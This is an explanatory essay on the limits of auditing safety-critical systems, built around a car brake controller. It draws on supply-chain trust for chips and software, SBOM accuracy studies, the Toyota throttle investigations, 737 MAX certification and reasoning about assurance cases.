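This protection is only partial. Design tools tend to place connected gates close together, so the first factory can guess many of the missing connections. It could also sabotage the chip without understanding the design, for example by making the chip fail early. The second factory sees much more of the design and must be trustworthy. It must also align its layers precisely with the first factory's. Few pairs of companies are set up for this, and the extra cost is hard to justify for a microcontroller that sells for a few dollars.

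The chip company can choose these protections only before it sends the layout to the foundry. A brake supplier that buys a microcontroller from a catalogue can ask which protections the chip has, but the auditor would need the layout to check the answer.

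## Tracing components through the supply chain

The brake supplier may not know which companies' work is inside the microcontroller it bought. Carmakers call a company that sells to them directly a tier 1 supplier, and that company's suppliers are tier 2. Here the brake supplier is tier 1, the chip company is tier 2, and the foundry and the licensor of the processor core are tier 3. If every company had ten suppliers, the carmaker could depend on 1,000 tier 3 companies but have contracts with only the ten in tier 1. Many companies also keep their suppliers' names secret for commercial reasons.

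### What comes with a catalogue chip

Besides the processor core, the chip company may have licensed the circuits that handle memory, security and messages on the car's internal network. Licensors often encrypt these designs. The chip company's design tools can decrypt a block to simulate it and turn it into gates, but neither the company's engineers nor an auditor can read the code. They can only test what the block does in the situations they think of.

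The encryption may not even keep attackers out. In 2017, researchers at the University of Florida found flaws in the IEEE standard for encrypting circuit designs. They could recover the hidden code without the key and insert a trojan into an encrypted design.

The microcontroller also contains software that the brake supplier did not write, such as the program that starts the chip. Other parts of the brake controller, such as a pressure sensor, can have their own processors and firmware (software stored permanently in a device). An auditor who has read all of the brake supplier's source code has therefore not seen all the software that affects the brakes.

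The supplier's own code may use libraries that depend on other libraries. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend, directly or indirectly, on the libraries in XZ Utils. A brake controller uses far fewer libraries than a desktop computer, but its developers probably write in C, which has no standard system for recording a project's libraries, and a developer can copy a useful file into the project.

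### Inventory, provenance and content

An auditor needs to know which parts a product contains, where they came from and what they do. The answers require different evidence:

| | Question | Evidence about a pressure sensor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | Which parts are in the product? | Model number, firmware version and hash |
| Provenance | Who made each part, and who has handled it? | Manufacturer's signature, build record, shipping records |
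| Content | What does the part do? | Design review, tests or proof |

This kind of inventory is called a bill of materials. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components in a form that other programs can read, and a hardware bill of materials does the same for physical parts.

For software, provenance can be a signed record of the build. Enyedi describes the SLSA format, which records who built a program, the instructions and settings they used, and the hashes of the components that went into it. Sigstore lets developers sign software with short-lived keys tied to their online identities. It records each signature in a public log, where outsiders can look for unauthorized signatures.

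Suppose an engineer at the sensor company adds code that makes the sensor report zero pressure after 5,000 hours of use. The company builds the firmware on a secure server and signs it, and the distributor delivers the sensor untouched. The inventory lists the right model, version and hash, and the provenance record is accurate at every step. An auditor could check both completely and still not discover the added code. The XZ back door was similar in that an authorised maintainer released it.

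An auditor can also learn something about a component's content without knowing its provenance. A proof that the sensor's firmware always reports the pressure to within 1% would hold regardless of who wrote the firmware, provided the proof's assumptions about the chip are right. Now that AI agents can write such proofs cheaply, an auditor could demand them for some purchased software instead of more paperwork about its origin. But the auditor would need the firmware's binary, which the sensor company may not want to hand over.

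Inventories are most useful after someone discovers a flaw. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw that let attackers take over computers remotely through a widely used logging library. Many organisations did not know which of their products contained the library and had to search for it. An organisation with accurate SBOMs could have found the affected products quickly. Enyedi cites measurements showing that attackers continued to exploit the flaw for years.

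### How accurate software inventories are

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six popular SBOM tools on 3,287 public software projects. They measured agreement between two tools by dividing the number of components both listed by the length of the longer list. If one tool listed 100 components and the other 60, with 30 in common, the agreement would be 30%. Agreement across pairs of tools averaged 12.8% for Java projects, 10.1% for Python and 7.8% for C and C++, the languages most common in embedded controllers.

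Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the standards don't say clearly whether a list should include indirect dependencies. So Wang and colleagues also identified the components of 100 Python projects by hand and compared the tools' lists with their own. The best tool found 58.5% of the components on average, but it produced usable lists for only 36 of the projects. The runner-up found 43%. One tool found none, listing only the project itself for half the projects and only the SBOM tool for the other half.

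Part of the problem is that the projects themselves leave out information. About three-quarters of the components in the hand-checked sample had no stated version, so no tool could have reported the right one without guessing.

In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) examined 10,000 software bills of materials (SBOMs) generated by GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code. None met the minimum that the US government set in 2021, because all lacked suppliers' names. Omitting a supplier's name is less serious than omitting a component, but an auditor could not use these SBOMs to find out who made each component.

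Both studies ran automatic tools on public source code. A brake supplier that keeps careful records of its own builds could do much better. An auditor can also compare the list with the finished binary. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes JBomAudit, a tool that does this for Java programs.

### What American and European rules require

In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 13 other countries raised the recommended minimum for what a software bill of materials (SBOM) should contain. According to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), an SBOM should now include indirect dependencies, a hash of each component and the signature of whoever compiled the SBOM. It should also distinguish information its author doesn't know from information they are withholding.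 This last change may be the most valuable to an auditor, because it shows where to ask questions.

CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a new flaw does not affect them if the flawed component is not listed in their SBOM. That would be unsafe with the tools Wang and colleagues studied, because even the best one would miss about 40% of the components present. CISA also writes that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate", thanks to progress since 2021. But when Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with the October 2025 versions of the tools, average agreement was still below 9% for every language. The guidance excludes checks of accuracy and completeness, and it creates no legal duties.

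In January 2026, the White House budget office relaxed federal purchasing rules by withdrawing a requirement that software vendors attest to following secure development practices. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and objected that it had neglected insecure hardware. Federal agencies must still keep an inventory of the software and hardware they use, but each can decide whether to ask vendors for SBOMs. However, Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) reports that contractors for Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, will need component-level bills of materials for the whole supply chain. Since 2023, US law has also required an SBOM in applications to sell medical devices that can connect to the internet.

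The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes an SBOM part of the technical documentation for most products with digital elements. According to *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026), manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and most other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The SBOM only has to cover top-level dependencies, and manufacturers don't have to publish it. Medical devices, type-approved cars and certified aircraft equipment are exempt because they have their own rules, so the brake controller's auditor would not get an SBOM under the act.

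### Counterfeit chips

Some parts are sold with a false statement of origin. A typical counterfeiter takes old chips from scrapped circuit boards, sands off the markings and prints new ones. The chip may pass a simple test and then fail early, or work only over a narrower temperature range than the one on its new label.

The US Senate Armed Services Committee investigated counterfeits in military electronics and published its report in May 2012. It found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. The committee traced over 100 of the cases through the supply chain, and it traced more than 70% of the parts in those cases to China. In one case, used chips sold as new ended up in equipment that detects ice on the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft.

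These figures show that counterfeits reached important equipment, but not what share of parts were counterfeit, because the committee did not count how many genuine parts the military bought. In a separate test, investigators at the Government Accountability Office ordered 16 parts through online trading sites, and none was genuine. Vendors even supplied parts for four orders in which the investigators had made up the part numbers. The test shows that a seller's description can be false, but the 16 parts were not a random sample of what the military buys.

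A brake supplier can avoid most of the risk of counterfeit chips by buying chips that are still in production from their manufacturer or its authorised distributors. The risk is greater during shortages and for trains and aircraft, which may need replacement chips long after the manufacturer has stopped making them. Laboratories can X-ray a suspect chip or open its package to read the markings on the silicon. A secret key inside the chip can also prove who made it, but a worn-out chip from a scrapped board would pass that test because its key is genuine.

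Counterfeiters also forge paperwork. From 2019 to 2023, AOG Technics, a small London dealer, sold more than 60,000 aircraft engine parts, many with forged certificates. Engineers at TAP Air Portugal became suspicious when a supposedly new part looked worn, and the engine maker Safran confirmed that the certificate was false. Digital signatures would have made this fraud much harder, because the dealer could not have produced Safran's signature.

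### Undeclared functions in inverters, buses and AI chips

Three disputes in 2025 concerned genuine products that might do more than their buyers knew.

In May, Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart Chinese-made solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, and found communication devices that the product documents did not list. According to the report, which TechCentral republished, the experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Reuters's two unnamed sources feared that someone could use the devices to bypass the firewalls that protect the grid and switch equipment off remotely. The US energy department said that undocumented functions might not have been added with malicious intent.

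A radio on a circuit board is much easier to find than a few extra gates in a chip. Anyone who knew the inverter model could buy one and look. But the sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and pv magazine, a solar industry publication, wrote that it could not verify the report. Even finding a radio would not show why it was there, since a manufacturer might use one modem across several products and forget to document it. According to DW, nobody is known to have used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. Many home inverters connect openly to their manufacturer's servers, so an attacker who controlled those servers would not need a hidden radio.

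The Norwegian case produced better evidence. Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain that blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could access its bus through the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and that this access extended to the battery and power controls. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus. The VDL bus could not receive software updates wirelessly. The cameras on the Yutong bus were not connected to the internet, and Ruter reported no sign that Yutong had misused its access.

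Other operators can repeat this test, and they can disconnect the bus by removing its SIM card. The comparison is weak evidence about Chinese and Dutch manufacturers in general, because it involved one bus from each and the buses differed in age. Many new Western vehicles also accept wireless updates. No test in 2025 could determine whether Yutong will ever send a harmful update, because it could not examine updates that did not exist yet.

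On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American politicians' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track its chips and shut them down. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches, but neither side published measurements.

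The regulator could have proved its case by demonstrating a back door, but Nvidia had no comparable way to prove that there was none. The H20's silicon measures about 814 square millimetres. An electron microscope would need about three and a half years to image it at the speed the German researchers reached on their 28-nanometre chip, and the H20's much smaller features would require finer images. Outsiders also lack the layout to compare the images with. Both sides also had other motives, since China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips and Nvidia wanted to keep its Chinese customers.

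### Choosing whom to trust

If auditors can't inspect every part, buyers can still choose parts from sources they have reason to trust. For software, Enyedi proposes repositories of modules that human experts have reviewed and certified. Each module would have a signed build record and an exact description of how other software may use it, and AI agents would assemble programs only from certified modules. One careful review could then serve thousands of products, but a reviewer's mistake would affect all of them, and the repository would be an attractive target for attackers. Enyedi considers formal verification too expensive for most modules. That is less true since Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries, and a repository could now require a proof of certain properties as well as a reviewer's signature.

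The US Defense Department began a trusted foundry programme for chips with IBM in 2004. The programme accredits factories that control access, vet staff and track each chip. This makes tampering harder, and the government can inspect the factories and prosecute offenders. In 2015 IBM handed its chip factories over to GlobalFoundries, which was owned by an investment fund of the Abu Dhabi government. The factories stayed in the United States, but the Defense Department had to decide whether to trust the new owner. GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced chips in 2018, so the military had to look elsewhere for those. In 2020 the department announced a "zero trust" approach, under which it assumes that no source is safe and relies more on checking the chips themselves.

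Governments are also restricting equipment by country of origin. *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) listed foreign-made inverters as a national security threat in July. A month later, the FCC exempted inverters eligible for an American manufacturing tax credit and extended the ban to wired models, according to *FCC removes eligible 45X inverters from foreign ban, includes wired ones* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). President Trump then banned imports of inverters, transformers and other power equipment that could put the grid at risk, according to *Trump bans foreign power equipment over national security risks* (Norman, 2026).

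A ban like this is easy to enforce, and it makes sense if a buyer thinks a foreign government might order a manufacturer to sabotage its products, but it does not reveal what any inverter does. A domestic factory may use foreign chips and software libraries, and domestic engineers make mistakes and sometimes cheat.

Origin can also be misleading. For decades, governments around the world bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, partly because it was based in neutral Switzerland. In 2020, journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so they could read the messages. The machines did come from Switzerland, so tracing their origin would not have revealed the weakness. Buyers would have had to analyse the ciphers.

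## The auditor's access, time and independence

Even an auditor with every file, unlimited money and no stake in the result could not run a brake controller for 3 billion hours, or know that a specification covers a situation nobody has imagined. Real auditors also work under institutional limits. They see only part of the evidence, much of which the maker prepared, and they have to finish on a fixed budget. The maker often chooses and pays them. Their certificate covers one version of a product that will soon change. Better rules could loosen these limits, so after an accident it is worth working out whether the cause was an institutional limit or one that no auditor could have overcome.

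The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who drew a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. Repeating a measurement at a chimney is also much easier than repeating a review of 100,000 lines of code, so a lenient software auditor would be harder to catch.

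### NASA's study of Toyota's throttle

In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the engine's throttle with sensors, a motor and software. From 2000 to 2010, the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), received 3,054 reports of Toyotas accelerating when their drivers did not intend it. In 2010 it asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could be the cause.

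NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes the most thorough outside study of a car's software up to that time. The engineers had more than 280,000 lines of source code from the 2005 Camry's engine computer. They searched it with several automatic tools, used model checking on parts of the throttle control, and built simulations that they compared with real cars. They also exposed six cars, all from owners who had complained, to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels.

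They found one pedal in which a tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal that grows out of tin plating, had caused a partial short circuit. This could make the throttle jump by a limited amount, but the driver could override it with the brakes. They found no software fault that would open the throttle by itself, and concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings in the complaints. But they added that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing or analysis could show that such complex electronics had no errors.

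Part of the difficulty was technical. NASA estimated that owners typically report unintended acceleration about once every 1.4 billion miles. Toyota's tests of complete systems covered 35 million miles. Even if every report reflected a real electronic fault, those tests had only about a 2.5% chance of encountering one.

NASA's study of Toyota's software ran from mid-April to mid-August 2010. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need 70 weeks just to read the code once. According to NASA's software appendix, the engineers worked in offices that Toyota controlled, on computers that Toyota supplied, and had agreed not to take the code away. Toyota cooperated, flying in specialists from Japan and responding to more than 100 requests. But the engineers did not start building a version of the complete program for automatic testing until mid-July, so they had only intermediate results when the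 study ended. They also did not analyse all of the code's recursion, in which functions call themselves.

The US Department of Transportation gave the public a simpler message. In its announcement, a NASA engineer stated that the team "found no evidence" that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. This was accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the electronics had been found safe. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that has long criticised Toyota, complained that independent experts could hardly work out how NASA and NHTSA had reached their conclusions.

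### What other experts found with more time

In 2007, a 2005 Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The resulting lawsuit gave a second group of experts access to Toyota's code. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Michael Barr (2013) says he led seven engineers in reviewing the code from January 2012 for people suing the company. Companies usually resist requests to see their code. In *Firmware Forensics*, Barr says the typical compromise lets approved experts read it in a locked room, on a computer with no network connection or printer.

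Barr's slides for the trial, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, contradict several things that NASA had believed:

| | NASA's team | Barr's team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time with the code | 4 months | About 18 months |
| Main processor's memory | Corrects flipped bits | Has no such protection |
| Backup copies of critical variables | Always kept | Missing for some, including the throttle command |
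| Peak use of the stack | 41% (Toyota's figure) | 94%, before counting recursion |
| Code of the second processor, which monitors the first | Did not receive it | Reviewed it |

The stack is the memory a program uses to keep track of functions it has started but not finished. If the stack overflows, it overwrites whatever is stored next to it. Toyota had set aside 4,096 bytes for the stack and calculated that the program would need at most 1,688. Barr found that this calculation omitted about 350 functions and some of the operating system's stack use. By his figures, fewer than 250 bytes were left for recursion.

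The program ran 24 tasks side by side. One of them, which the court called Task X to protect Toyota's secrets, calculated the throttle position and ran most of the safeguards against a throttle fault. Barr testified that a single flipped bit could stop Task X without the other safeguards detecting it. When experts deliberately stopped it in a moving car, the driver lost control of the throttle for more than 30 seconds. Barr concluded that this was more likely than not the cause of the crash.

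In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota faces the wrath of a jury* (2013), this was the first jury to blame an electronic flaw for unintended acceleration in a Toyota, and the company settled with Bookout before sunrise the next day.

Toyota has always denied that its electronics were at fault. It blamed floor mats that trapped the accelerator, pedals that stuck and, in the Bookout case, driver error. Toyota (2012) said that several independent evaluations had confirmed the safety of its throttle system. According to Toyota (2013), another jury found for the company two weeks before the Bookout verdict, in a case about a fatal crash in a 2006 Camry. But that case concerned the lack of a system that lets the brakes override the accelerator.

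Whether software caused the Oklahoma crash is still disputed. Koopman (2014), another of the plaintiffs' experts, pointed to 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the throttle was open while Bookout was braking. But Barr could not identify the exact defect with certainty, partly because restarting the car erases the evidence. His theory also explains a long runaway only if the driver was already braking when Task X stopped, because the second processor would normally cut the throttle soon after the driver pressed or released the brake. But a driver who is braking has usually let go of the accelerator, in which case the last throttle command would have been to idle. Barr answered that whatever damaged the memory could also have changed the throttle command, which is possible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

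NHTSA denied a petition about surging Corollas (*Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition*, 2015) and a request that Toyota correct software defects (*Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition*, 2016). According to Safety Research & Strategies' *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition*, the regulator called Barr's theories unproven and noted that they concerned a different vehicle with different electronics.

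An auditor only has to decide whether Toyota had shown that its throttle control was safe, and the testimony is much stronger on that question than on what happened in one crash. NASA's analysis relied on a stack figure and a description of the memory that were apparently wrong, and it left out one of the two processors. Even Toyota did not have the second processor's source code, which belonged to its supplier, Denso. NASA's engineers were highly skilled, but in four months they could not check everything they were told.

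In late 2026, AI companies gave outside evaluators terms that are better in some respects. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, open-ended access like that of employees. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's four outside assessors also publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

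### Delegation and the 737 MAX

The FAA lets some employees of manufacturers such as Boeing approve parts of a design on its behalf, a practice called delegation. The manufacturer pays these employees, but when they find that a design complies with the rules, the finding counts as the FAA's. Most aviation authorities do something similar, because manufacturers employ specialists whom a regulator could not easily hire.

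Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that this led Boeing to add the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that would make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. False readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

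The FAA then invited NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification, and their findings appear in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had known that MCAS existed, but Boeing's descriptions of it were scattered across many documents and went to separate groups. Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing without updating some of the certification documents. It also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that decided on training did not fully understand the system.

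The FAA initially kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The reviewers found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA. They believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

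They also questioned Boeing's assumptions. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have moved only

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

by then, which Boeing thought pilots could easily correct. The reviewers found no studies that supported the FAA guidance behind the four seconds, and several in which pilots took much longer. In about nine seconds, MCAS could reach 2.5 degrees, its limit for a single activation.

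The transport committee of the US House of Representatives, which had the power to demand internal records, reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, although some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew. In 2016, FAA officials agreed to a request from Boeing's chief technical pilot to leave MCAS out of the manual, without knowing that the system now worked at low speeds. In a survey that year, 39% of the Boeing employees with delegated authority who responded reported potential undue pressure.

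In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, in 2022.

Delegation therefore contributed to the failure but does not fully explain it. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a regulator can delegate extensively without compromising safety if it understands the design and supervises the work. An FAA engineer reading the same scattered documents might also have missed the danger. The software apparently did what its designers had specified, as in the Warsaw landing.

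Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time they indicate a problem. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about systems that act without a pilot's command. The same law bars the FAA from delegating decisions about critical new features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. It also penalises interference with employees who represent the FAA. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect those employees' pay.

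Delegation continues despite these changes. In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft. It partly restored this power in September 2025, with the FAA and Boeing issuing certificates in alternate weeks. It also renewed Boeing's broader delegated authority for three years from June 2025.

### Accepting the maker's tools

An auditor who cannot check all of a developer's work also cannot check all of the developer's tools. Aviation deals with this through tool qualification, in which the developer shows that a tool is reliable enough for a particular job. The FAA requires qualification only if the tool replaces or automates required work and nobody checks its output.

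If nobody checks the output of a program that writes flight control code, that program needs nearly as much evidence as the flight control software itself. A test tool can miss an error but cannot add one to the aircraft, so its developer usually has to show only that it does what its users need. Compilers usually do not need to be qualified, because engineers test the compiled binary. At Level A, the flight software's developer must also account for any instructions the compiler added that do not correspond to the source code.

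This is a sensible way to spend limited effort, but the evidence comes largely from the developer or the tool's vendor and applies only to the version, settings and uses that they examined. Toyota's figure of 1,688 bytes, for example, came from a commercial tool that, according to its manual, could not handle recursion, and NASA knew that Toyota's code contained recursion. Toyota responded by more than doubling the space, but the calculation had missed much else as well. An auditor should therefore check the code against the conditions in the tool's manual, as well as asking whether the tool is qualified.

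### Certifying a change

When a developer updates a certified system, it usually analyses which parts the change could affect and rechecks only those. Repeating all of the work for every update would be so expensive that companies might put off useful repairs. But partial rechecking makes the auditor depend on the developer's judgement about what the change affects.

Whole aircraft are certified in a similar way. The original 737 received its certificate in 1967, and Boeing had the MAX certified as a modified version, subject to some of the 1967 rules and some newer ones. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show that the changed parts and anything they affect comply, while the rest keeps its earlier approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that it worked well for separate changes but did not adequately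 address their combined effect on the aircraft and its crew.

Changes to the brake controller could cause the same problem. One update might slow the controller's response to a wheel-speed sensor, and another might make the sensor report less often. The auditor could find each delay acceptable on its own, but together they could make the anti-lock system react too late.

### What the safety record shows

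The best argument for present practice is that flying is extremely safe. In 2019 the chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review credited the FAA's certification process with a major role in this safety record. He said that airliners averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, and that American airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. Defenders of DO-178C, the aviation software standard, can add that investigators have not publicly attributed any fatal airliner crash to certified software that failed to meet its requirements.

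The world's airliners fly roughly a billion hours in 20 years. By the rule for failure-free testing, a billion hours without such a crash would justify 95% confidence that these crashes happen less than about three times in a billion hours. No test before certification could provide evidence nearly this strong.

But the figure is an average, and most of those hours came from aircraft types that had been in service for years. The MAX had made only about 650,000 flights when regulators grounded it, so its two crashes amount to one per 325,000 flights, around eight times the worldwide rate. The crashes do not count against DO-178C's record if the test is whether software met its requirements, but passengers' safety also depends on the requirements being right.

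The record also cannot show how much the standard contributed, because airliners have duplicate computers and well-trained pilots, and airlines and regulators learn from minor incidents. Evidence about individual requirements is thin and mixed. In 2000 Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson studied the control software of a small satellite and found that the tests needed for modified condition/decision coverage revealed important errors that ordinary functional tests had missed. But the C-130J military transport's software, developed under an earlier version of the standard, gave a different result. British analysts found little difference in the rate of errors between its Level A and Level B code, although only Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage.

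The developers and auditors of certified aviation software may well be doing the right things without knowing which of them matter most. This is a good reason to be careful about dropping requirements, even ones that look like bureaucracy. There is less reason to expect the same results in an industry that adopts aviation's paperwork without its duplicate hardware, cautious designs and public accident investigations.

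## Measuring and reducing what must be taken on trust

However well an audit goes, its users must take some things on someone's word. These things, called the audit's residual trust, include the trusted base of the auditor's conclusion, such as a chip that nobody opened, and the auditor's honesty and skill.

Residual risk is the chance of harm that remains after engineers have taken safety measures. It can be high when residual trust is low, and vice versa. Brake pads leave some risk because they wear out, but they require little trust because anyone with a test track can measure how fast they wear. A microcontroller with no hidden circuits adds no risk of sabotage, but the carmaker has to take the chip company's word that there are none. Some safety measures lower the risk but increase how much must be taken on trust. For example, a supplier could add a second chip to monitor the first,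 but buy it from a company that keeps its design secret.

### Assurance cases

An auditor can find out which parts of a safety claim must be taken on trust by asking for the whole argument in writing. An assurance case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim, such as that a brake controller fails less than once in 100 million hours. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones, for example that the specification is right, that the binary meets it and that the chip carries out the binary's instructions, and keeps dividing until each claim is supported directly by evidence. At every step, the developer must also explain why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. Holloway and Graydon found few such explanations in DO-178C.

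ISO 26262 requires a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, and Britain's armed forces have long required one for their aircraft. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, which should have identified this danger. In an independent review published in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work when it should not have.

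Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who write a safety case to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted analysts to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern. Good outside reviewers help, but they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to search systematically for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the argument, and to record each one and its answer. Someone can also write a countercase arguing that the main claim is false.

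*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of a claim, such as a video of the brakes failing on a test track. An undercutting defeater only removes a reason to believe the claim. If the timer on the test rig was faulty, the brakes may still work, but the test results no longer support the claim that they do.

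Some researchers measure confidence by counting how many defeaters, or doubts about an argument, have been resolved. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), an argument with 20 defeaters, 18 of them resolved, would score 18|20. The score doesn't show how much resolving each defeater adds to confidence. It also favors teams that identify fewer defeaters, because a team that thinks of only five and resolves them all scores 5|5.

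In later work, described in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single number can express confidence. They separately assess the evidence for the claim, the defeaters, and the remaining doubts, which someone has to accept before the case is complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tried their method on an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It found that analysts set aside doubts they consider minor and weigh the remaining evidence, and that the method leaves them to choose their own thresholds for sufficient evidence.

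No method can make people look for problems they don't want to find, and the Nimrod team could have filled in a list of defeaters as carelessly as it filled in the hazard log. But an outside auditor can add doubts to a written list and check the answers.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated failure rate is valid only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when the calculated probability is tiny:

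P(failure) = P(failure | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

In their example, a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, a one in 1,000 chance that the catastrophe will happen. The second half of the formula is the product of these two chances, one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about 1,000 times the report's.

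One chance in 1,000 of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, although they know a patient's life may depend on the arithmetic. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. A physicist had put the chance that it would create a disastrous black hole at less than 1 in 10^40. The chance of a mistake in the safety assessment is much larger, so it accounts for nearly all of any upper limit on the risk.

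A flawed argument can make most estimates too high or too low, but a calculated probability of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and it could be too low by much more.

The doubt about an argument grows with the number of things it assumes. Suppose the case for a brake controller depends on five assumptions, and an assessor is 99% sure of each:

- The specification is right.
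- The binary meets the specification.
- The processor's design follows its manual.
- The chip matches its layout.
- Every car runs the approved binary.

Suppose an audit relies on five assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 5% if no two can be false together, 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%, if they are independent, and 1% if they are either all true or all false. An assessor who doesn't know how the assumptions are related has to allow for 5%.

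Now suppose that the controller fails once in 100 million hours if the argument is sound, and once in 100,000 hours if it isn't. A million cars that each run for an hour a day take less than three years to drive a billion hours. The number of failures to expect in that time is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 10,000 ≈ 510

| Improvement | Expected failures in a billion hours |
| --- | --- |
| None | 510 |
| Make the calculated failure rate ten times lower | 501 |
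| Halve the doubt about the argument | 260 |

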